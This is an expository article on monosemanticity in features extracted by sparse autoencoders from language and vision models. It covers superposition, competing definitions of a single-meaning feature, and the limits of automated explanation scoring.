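# Monosemanticity of features extracted from language and vision models, and the evidence that many are polysemantic

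## Neurons, superposition and extracted features

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. This requires parts that a person can understand one at a time. A part is monosemantic if it responds to, or stands for, a single concept at some stated level of detail, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Since 2023, many researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract new parts from trained models, hoping that these would be monosemantic where the models' own parts seemed not to be. They still disagree about how often the extracted parts are monosemantic.

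### Neurons and activation vectors

Many layers of a neural network are made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each input, and this list is the layer's activation vector. In a language model, the layer produces one such vector for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

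The list can be treated as a point in a space with 512 axes, one for each neuron. A single neuron is then one direction in that space, and a combination of neurons is another. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used this picture to discuss image models. Nothing in the geometry makes the axes more meaningful than the directions between them. The reason to look at the axes anyway is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which can lead training to align concepts with neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a "privileged basis", which encourages this alignment without guaranteeing it.

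Neural networks would be easier to understand if each neuron represented one concept. The number of states a network can be in grows exponentially with its size, so nobody can survey them all, and people have to understand it through parts that make sense separately. Some neurons do represent one concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. They also found a car neuron whose incoming weights favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. When the neurons at both ends of a connection have a clear meaning, the weight between them does too, and a person can read a small algorithm from the network.

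### The cat and car neuron

This approach did not work for other neurons in the same network. The best-known is unit 55 of layer mixed4e, which *Feature Visualization* reported first. The article used a technique that starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the neuron fires strongly. It generated several such images, with an extra term that pushed them to differ from one another, and they showed cats and foxes, but also cars. The article concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks.

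In 2020 Olah and colleagues made this neuron their standard example of polysemanticity, listing cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs among the things that activate it. They rejected the possibility that cats and cars share some subtle visual property, because the generated images showed recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers re-examined that conclusion in 2026. Language models appeared to have the same problem, if anything in a worse form. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

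Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships between concepts, and nobody can consider them separately.

### Superposition

Olah and colleagues also found a clue in InceptionV1 to how polysemantic neurons arise. The car neuron described above is in a middle-to-late layer. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, instead of keeping a separate neuron for cars. They called this superposition and guessed that it leaves more neurons free for other uses, since later layers can still tell a car from a dog as long as the two rarely appear together.

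Elhage and colleagues turned the guess into a general hypothesis. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is active, others that overlap with it look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if the concepts are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs.

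Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks would do this by training very small ones on artificial data. Each network had to compress a list of made-up concepts $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$, then rebuild the original as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. Here $W$ is a learned matrix whose columns are the directions assigned to the concepts, $W^{T}$ is its transpose, and $b$ is a learned offset. When the concepts were active most of the time, the networks represented only as many as $h$ had dimensions. As the concepts became rarer, the networks represented more of them, using directions that were not all perpendicular. Networks without the ReLU never did this.

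The smallest useful example of superposition has three concepts in two dimensions. If A, B and C are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A can be at (0, 1), B at (0.87, −0.5) and C at (−0.87, −0.5). Reading a concept back means multiplying the stored point by that concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adding the two products, and setting any negative result to zero.

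| Concepts present | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | A read back | B read back | C read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a concept appears alone, the network recovers it exactly, because its overlap with the other two is negative and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. When two concepts appear together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out. If each concept is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on fewer than 1% of inputs, so the network can represent a third concept with only a small loss of accuracy. The two axis columns show that axis 1 responds to B and C with opposite signs, while axis 2 changes with all three. Studied one at a time, both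 axes therefore look polysemantic, even though each concept has its own direction.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen, and that in their toy networks it is the true description and not merely a convenient one. They called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and suspected that some of the geometry they found, which included pentagons and tetrahedra, was peculiar to the toy networks. Superposition has nonetheless remained central to this line of work. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, still regarded interference as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining its circuits in general.

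### An observation and one explanation of it

Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron activates on inputs that look unrelated. Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens, namely that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes confusion.

Neurons can appear polysemantic even without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent only two concepts, along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons would respond to both concepts even though there are as many neurons as concepts, and rotating the axes to match those directions would give each concept its own axis. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single quantity that the observer has no name for.

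Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons when they tried to train models without superposition. They forced activations to be so sparse that neurons typically fired one at a time, which rules superposition out, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they considered a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can assign all its probability to the correct token in that context but must split it evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2,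 or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favors it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, and they turned to decomposing trained models instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, rotating the axes will not be enough, because there are more directions to find than axes. The task is then dictionary learning, which means finding a large set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can do this with little compute. It is a small, separate network trained on activation vectors recorded from the model under study, which stays unchanged.

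Let $x$ be one activation vector, with $D$ numbers in it, and let $F$ be the number of features the SAE has available, its dictionary width. $F$ is usually much larger than $D$. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature $i$ from 1 to $F$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a learned list of $D$ weights, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and $b_i$ is a learned offset for that feature. The ReLU is the non-linearity, and it sets a feature's activation to exactly zero when the dot product plus $b_i$ is negative. A negative $b_i$ therefore acts as a threshold that filters out weak interference.

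The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the features that fired:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $c$ is a learned constant vector, and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector the feature adds when it fires. An extracted feature therefore has two parts that training adjusts separately, a rule for when it fires ($e_i$ and $b_i$) and a direction it adds ($d_i$).

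Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \,\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the recorded activation vectors, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activation at a rate $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. A higher $\lambda$ generally gives fewer active features on each input (a lower L0, the average number active) and a worse reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version with different letters. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder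 directions long. Bricken and colleagues had prevented this in 2023 by fixing every $d_i$ at length 1.

The triangle shows why the penalty might lead to the right directions. A dictionary made of the two axes and their negatives can rebuild B exactly, but it needs two features, with activations of 0.87 and 0.5, for a penalty of 1.37λ. A dictionary made of the triangle's own directions rebuilds B with one feature, for a penalty of λ. When concepts mostly occur one at a time, the dictionary with the lowest penalty uses the network's own directions.

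The loss measures how accurately and sparsely the features reconstruct the activations, and it has no term for what the features mean. Researchers hope that minimizing it will produce monosemantic features if the superposition picture is right. The loss also doesn't depend on what the model later does with the activations, so the model's output can serve as a separate check on the features.

Some dictionary-learning algorithms are more powerful than the sparse autoencoder (SAE), but Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information that the model itself cannot read, whereas an SAE's encoder has roughly the same computing power as one of the model's layers.

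### The founding results

Two groups published SAE results on language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) described an ideal monosemantic feature as one that activates only on text corresponding to a single real-world feature. They reported features that fired only on full stops, on the word "the" or on newline characters. Another feature fired mainly on apostrophes but missed some, because other features covered those in contractions such as "we'll" and "don't".

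The other group, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, studied about the simplest language model that has the problem, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096. Their main example was a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 98% where the feature fired strongly and 25% where it was barely active. No neuron matched the feature, and the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When they held the feature at its highest observed value while the model wrote, the text changed in the way the feature's label would suggest.

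Bricken and colleagues had picked that example because it was easy to test, so they also scored a random sample by hand. One author interpreted each item without knowing whether it was a neuron or an extracted feature, and rated the interpretation out of 14. The rating gave up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the feature's effects on the next token fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. The rater looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in the inputs that activate them most. The sample contained 162 neurons and features, with 412 separately scored bands of activation strength. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis, while the median band for the extracted features scored 12.

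This very large gap did a great deal to make SAEs popular. But it rests on one rater, from the team that built the method, and on a scale that does not quite measure whether a feature has one meaning. An accurate but vague interpretation would lose at most the 3 points for specificity. The researchers claimed that the features were much more monosemantic than the neurons, but wrote that they did not believe the features were "completely monosemantic", since weak activations might still mix meanings. The features also did not capture everything the layer did. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictive accuracy, as measured by its loss, and the widest dictionary raised this to 94.5%.

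A one-layer model has very limited capabilities, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually use. Templeton and colleagues addressed this in May 2024 by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on any token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

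One of the features that did fire responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of error in code, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and found that the neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded to several unrelated contexts. Features also scored higher than neurons when a language model wrote and tested explanations for 100 of each. For 82% of the features checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of them did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

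"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) claimed less about single meanings than its title might suggest. It examined specificity in detail for only four features, chosen because they were easy to interpret, and the evidence was best for strong activations. At low strength, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired for other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure fired on repair instructions about which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues could not say whether the model was using strength to signal confidence, the sparse autoencoder was separating concepts imperfectly, or their own labels were slightly wrong. They found it even harder to measure whether a feature fires every time its concept appears. They also acknowledged that reconstruction error and sparsity are only proxies for interpretability, and that they had no independent standard for deciding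 how to trade one against the other. A larger dictionary does not solve this more basic problem.

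## What it means for a feature to have one meaning

A monosemantic feature is usually defined as one that responds to a single concept, but nobody has a list of all concepts, and the definition does not settle whether "bridge" is one concept or hundreds. Elhage and colleagues had the same difficulty defining "feature". They considered three working definitions without being confident in any. The one they had in mind as they wrote defines a feature as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Researchers cannot check whether a property meets this definition by examining the network they actually have.

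### Four readings

Most commonly, a feature is said to have one meaning if everything that makes it fire falls under one concept. Bricken and colleagues used this reading for their Arabic-script feature. They cared more about specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature fires) than sensitivity (whether the feature fires when the concept is present), because polysemantic neurons typically fire on clearly unrelated things. Their feature missed several examples of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead. These misses make it an incomplete detector of Arabic script but don't give it a second meaning.

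This reading requires someone to choose the concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines a concept as a category assigned to each input, such as statement or question for sentences, and noun or verb for words. A feature that fired on all French text would look mixed under the sentence labels, since French has both statements and questions. Other measures get a standard of similarity in other ways. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that two existing scores need human labels, and proposes one that needs neither labels nor a separate model to judge which inputs are alike. It uses the coherence of the SAE's own activations, in effect replacing a human standard of similarity with the network's.

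A second reading defines monosemanticity by the directions that represent concepts. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) gives a very strict version. It writes an activation vector as $h = Wa$, where $a$ lists how strongly each concept is present and the columns of $W$ are the concepts' directions. The representation is monosemantic when $W$ is the identity matrix, so that $h = a$ and each concept has its own dimension. The paper compares this to "grandmother cells", hypothetical brain cells that each respond to one specific thing, such as one's grandmother. A network in superposition cannot meet this definition, because it represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

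Elhage and colleagues used a more gradual measure of how far concept $i$ shares its direction with others:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ scaled to length 1. The sum is 0 if no other concept overlaps with it, and 1 or more if some group of other concepts can activate the direction as strongly as concept $i$ does. In the triangle of three concepts in two dimensions, each of the other two directions has a projection of −0.5, so the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Each concept therefore shares its direction with the others to a fair degree, even though the network recovers it exactly when it appears alone. For an extracted feature, researchers need to check whether the decoder direction points along the direction of a single concept. They know the concept directions in a toy network but have to estimate them in a real model, usually from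 examples labelled with the concept.

On the third reading, a feature has one meaning if it changes the output in one way when it fires. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. They held it at five times its maximum activation while the model evaluated code that multiplied 1 by 2. The model output 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs. In this case, the inputs that activate the feature and its effect on the output both correspond to addition.

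Counting a feature's effects is no easier than counting its concepts, because each feature slightly changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random starting points and looked for matching features. In one pair, both features responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predicted the full stop that comes next. They fired on almost exactly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on token scores across the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated. Bricken and colleagues treated every effect except the full stop as interference. This seems reasonable, but it means they had to decide which effects count.

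On the fourth reading, a feature has one meaning if a short description predicts when it fires. Researchers can test this on thousands of features by having language models write and check the descriptions. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat such tests as evidence about monosemanticity and not as its definition, because the result depends on the level of detail, the test data, the model that writes the description and the model that judges it. A more basic problem is that a short description such as "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" could perfectly predict the behaviour of a feature with two unrelated meanings.

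### Concepts, units and the level of detail

Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts that someone wants to explain. Each concept is mapped to a unit that explains it, which here is an extracted feature. Monosemanticity requires this mapping to be injective, meaning that different concepts map to different features. If "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" both map to the same feature, an observer who sees it fire cannot tell which of them is present. The condition applies to a concept set "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity", so whether a feature is monosemantic cannot be determined until someone specifies the set.

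Their framework has five criteria, of which monosemanticity is only one.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | No feature stands for two concepts | One feature fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles |
| Non-redundancy | No concept has two features | Two features both add the direction for colour |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | No feature represents Arabic script |
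| No dead units | Every feature has a concept | A feature never fires |
| Sparsity on each input | Few features fire at once | Thousands of features fire on one word, each with a clear meaning |

Zhang and Wang derive these five criteria from their goal of attributing parts of a model's behaviour to units that people understand. They include the last criterion because nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms. Monosemanticity is a property of individual features, so a dictionary could consist entirely of monosemantic features and still miss most concepts, or spread one concept over many features. Even a dictionary that met all five criteria might not reveal the causes of a model's behaviour, which also depend on how later layers use each feature.

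Non-redundancy can be hard to judge because the inputs that activate a feature may suggest a different meaning from the direction it adds. Zhang and Wang describe an SAE with several features that add nearly the same colour direction, each of which fires only in a particular context, such as gendered language. The SAE has no general colour feature. Each of these features stands for a narrow combination of colour and context if judged by its inputs, but they all stand for colour, and are redundant, if judged by their directions.

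Having a single meaning is also different from being atomic. A unit is atomic if an explanation does not divide it further. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for popular tourist attractions in their SAE with 1 million features. It fired on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Their SAE with 34 million features had one for the Golden Gate Bridge in particular. The broader feature has a single meaning if "tourist attraction" is on the list of concepts, but it is not atomic if the explanation has to distinguish one attraction from another.

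The level of detail also affects whether a dictionary's features can match concepts one-to-one. Suppose a layer represents $n$ concepts at the chosen level and the SAE has $m$ features. If $m$ is smaller than $n$, some concepts have no feature or some features cover several concepts. If $m$ is larger, the spare features are dead or duplicates. A one-to-one match requires $m = n$, but $n$ is unknown and changes with the level of detail. Zhang and Wang think researchers could in principle infer the right concept set for a real model, but only if the dictionary is close to the right width and people can verify concepts at that level of detail. They consider both conditions difficult to certify.

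A bad choice of concepts makes the definition useless. Every feature of a language model is monosemantic if the only concept is "text", and almost none are if every sentence is its own concept. The interesting choices lie between these extremes, but a researcher who picks the concepts after seeing the features can reach nearly any conclusion about how many are monosemantic.

### Hard cases

A feature that activates on both Socrates and Los Angeles seems to have two meanings, but justifying this requires explaining why "Socrates or Los Angeles" is not itself a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs, because researchers interpret features by looking at sets of examples. Under this definition, the inputs that activate a feature always form a concept. A feature is polysemantic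 only relative to human vocabulary, for example when it covers two separate concepts that people regard as unrelated at the chosen level of detail. This is consistent, but it means that a feature may seem polysemantic only because people lack a word for what its inputs have in common. The paper cites a 2026 argument that this is true of the cat and car neuron, which on that account detects a shape that cats and cars share.

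One way to test a proposed concept is to check whether it predicts anything new. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, discusses a hypothetical suggestion that a neuron for cats and cars really represents sleekness. If so, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. If the Socrates and Los Angeles feature represents famous names, it should fire on Plato and Chicago. If it doesn't, and no other proposal does better, then the label is just two concepts joined by "or", and it is fair to say that the feature has two meanings. However, the test can't rule out a unifying concept that nobody has thought of.

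Zhang and Wang use the example "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal." Here "Socrates" is a name, the subject of a premise, and a variable in an argument that would work equally well for anyone else. They conclude that attributing a model's answer to the word does not show which of these roles mattered. Similarly, a feature that fires on every occurrence of "Socrates" has one meaning if only people count as concepts, but several if logical roles count too.

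In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 features, one feature fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text. It also fires on words such as "special" and "this", which look like errors if only the inputs are considered. The feature is simpler to describe by its effect. It predicts noun phrases in mathematical writing, raising the scores of words like "denominator" and "latter", and all its triggers are words that a noun phrase can continue. A dictionary with 16,384 features had separate versions for different fields. The one for machine learning predicted "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra and topology predicted "quotient" and "subgroup". The original feature therefore has one meaning if the concept is mathematical prose and several if the concepts are fields of mathematics. A still larger dictionary had over a hundred features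 that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts, so it is not obvious where the splitting should stop.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to text that looks very different from one language to another. It was the most active feature, on average, on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The feature is highly polysemantic if concepts are strings of characters, but about as monosemantic as a feature can be if they are things in the world. Most people would assume the second definition, and it works better here because describing the feature as "the Golden Gate Bridge" also lets us predict that it will fire on photographs of the bridge, which we couldn't predict from a list of words.

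A feature is harder to classify when its strong activations share one meaning but its weak ones are mixed. The weak triggers of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are often related to the bridge, so the feature might have a single, graded meaning, with its activation measuring how close the input is to a central example. This explanation fits the Arabic-script feature less well, because most of its weakest triggers are not in Arabic script. Templeton and colleagues also suggested that interference between overlapping directions could cause weak activations, and reported that rounding them down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They were not very worried about weak activations, since strong ones affect the model's output most. This is a good reason to judge a feature mainly by its strong activations, but the weak ones could easily reflect a second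 meaning.

### One meaning and interpretable

Some definitions of monosemanticity require that people can understand the concept. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), for instance, says that a monosemantic feature corresponds to a "single, coherent, human-interpretable concept". Interpretability is better kept separate from having one meaning, because a feature can have either without the other. For example, people can understand a feature for both Socrates and Los Angeles, even though it has two meanings.

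A feature can have a single meaning that nobody has identified yet. Bricken and colleagues found three features that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. One fired more on letters and another more on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. The researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and worked out that it fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The feature had that meaning before they discovered it. Other features might stay unexplained for much longer. For example, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins might have a feature for a chemical structure that no chemist has described.

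A feature's meaning may also be close to a familiar concept without matching it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these features approximately matched the letter. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to track something like "b near the start". No description captured it fully. A rule for "b" had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). Someone testing only for "begins with b" would judge the feature faulty, when it may be a fairly coherent feature for something else.

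There is also an argument that a feature could be hard to interpret even if the model really uses it and the SAE has recovered it perfectly. In a one-layer model, a feature with activation $a$ adds approximately $a\,l_t$ to the score of each possible next token $t$, where $l_t$ is fixed. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, so the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens $s$ and $t$ is

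$$\frac{P(s)}{P(t)} = k\, e^{a(l_s - l_t)}$$

where $k$ covers the contributions of everything else. With $k$ fixed, an increase in $a$ can push the ratio in only one direction.

Suppose the training text contains many weather reports that describe a day and then sum up its temperature in one word. As the temperature rises, "hot" becomes steadily more likely relative to "cold". "Pleasant" becomes more likely relative to "unpleasant" up to about 20 degrees, and less likely after that. A single feature cannot produce both patterns. To produce the first, its activation has to move steadily with temperature, and then the likelihood of "pleasant" relative to "unpleasant" cannot rise and then fall.

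Two features can have one meaning in combination. In the table below, feature 1 favours "hot" over "cold", but each unit of its activation also adds 1 to the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "pleasant" and "unpleasant". Each unit of feature 2 subtracts 2 from that logarithm, so the two effects cancel when feature 1 is twice as active as feature 2.

| Temperature (°C) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Combined push towards "pleasant" |
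|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who studied feature 1 alone would find that it pushes hardest towards "pleasant" on 40-degree days, which makes no sense without feature 2. The model uses both features, and neither is an artefact of the SAE.

This argument only shows that such features are possible. The model could instead learn one feature for temperature and another for pleasantness, and people could understand both. The restriction to one direction applies only where features act directly on the token scores. In a deeper model, later layers can make the relationship nonlinear. Still, the argument means that a feature nobody can explain is not necessarily polysemantic or a sign that the SAE has failed.

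### A working definition

From here on, a feature is monosemantic, relative to a stated set of concepts, if nearly all the inputs that activate it above a stated strength fall under one concept in the set. In symbols, feature $i$ is monosemantic if there is a concept $C$ in the set such that

$$P(\text{input falls under } C \mid f_i(x) > \tau) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, $\tau$ is the minimum strength and $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions allowed. With 5% of exceptions allowed, the Arabic-script feature is monosemantic for activations above 5, where 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script. It is not monosemantic over its whole range, where the figure is 81%.

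A feature is polysemantic if two or more concepts, unrelated at the chosen level of detail, each cover a substantial share of the inputs that activate it. Some features are neither monosemantic nor polysemantic, because the inputs that don't fit their main concept may be noise or may belong to a concept missing from the chosen set. Each concept has to be narrow enough to exclude most of the model's inputs, and researchers should choose the concepts before looking at the features. Separate evidence is needed to show whether a feature also has a single direction, a single effect or a short description.

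## Judging features by the inputs that activate them

To find out what a feature means, a researcher usually runs the model on a large body of text, collects the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and writes down what they have in common. People can find a pattern in almost any handful of examples, so researchers test the explanation by using it to predict the feature's activations on passages its writer did not see. The accuracy of those predictions is the explanation's score. An SAE with a million features needs a million explanations, so language models now write the explanations and make the predictions, a practice known as automated interpretation. Researchers often use the scores as a measure of monosemanticity, although the scores directly measure how well an explanation predicts a feature's activations.

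### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. As Zhang and Wang describe the procedure, GPT-4 received five 64-token excerpts in which a neuron was most active, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation. In a separate step called simulation, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

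Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and listed limitations that may explain why. A neuron might represent many concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Even the good scores were not very reliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons fired on all and only the text that matched their explanations, and found high error rates even for the most confident explanations.

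Simulation also favours broad explanations. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every case where the feature fires, but also predicts that it will fire in many cases where it doesn't. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" makes no false predictions but misses the cases with "won't". Researchers usually run simulation on passages where the feature fires, which include few cases that would reveal the broad explanation's false predictions.

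Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the numerical guesses with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model judge reads the explanation and some passages, and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, the judge reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. An explanation that names the right word but ignores its context can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection, so it helps to have both scores.

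Detection and fuzzing are both much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with an open model would cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also had people rate 81 explanations, and the correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. By this measure, the two cheaper methods do at least about as well as simulation, but no method comes close to replacing human raters.

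SAE features did significantly better than neurons on these tests, and wider SAEs did better than narrower ones. Sparsity may explain part of the advantage over neurons. When Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token, the neurons became easier to explain, but they still scored well below SAE features.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tests each explanation on 50 activating and 50 random passages, while Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each. Researchers also use different prompts and judges. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in automated-interpretation scores.

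### How a feature with two meanings can pass

Zhang and Wang consider a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If a test draws 1,000 tokens independently at random, the chance that none of them activates the feature is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. In that case, the explanation "mentions of Socrates" correctly predicts that the feature won't fire on any of the tokens, so it gets a perfect score despite missing half of what the feature responds to. "Mentions of bicycles" would also get a perfect score if the sample contained no mentions of bicycles.

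Paulo and colleagues' version of detection avoids this problem because the feature fires in half of the test passages. If Socrates and Los Angeles are equally common among the activating passages, the explanation "mentions of Socrates" correctly classifies about 50 of the 100 activating passages and all 100 of the others. Its accuracy is 75%, low enough that a researcher would probably notice something is missing. But if Los Angeles accounts for only 5% of the activating passages, the accuracy rises to 97.5%, and few people would look further.

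A balanced sample can expose a trigger that the explanation omits, but the explanation "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would still score 100%. Zhang and Wang conclude that automated-interpretation scores alone don't support claims of monosemanticity. They are right logically, but a high score for a very short explanation is still some evidence of monosemanticity, because many mixed features would be hard to describe in a few words.

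### What the strongest activations hide

The problem is worse if both the explanation and the test come from the strongest activations. Suppose every mention of Socrates activates the feature more strongly than any mention of Los Angeles. Someone reading the top 20 passages would see only Socrates, and their explanation would pass a test drawn from the top of the range even though it leaves out Los Angeles.

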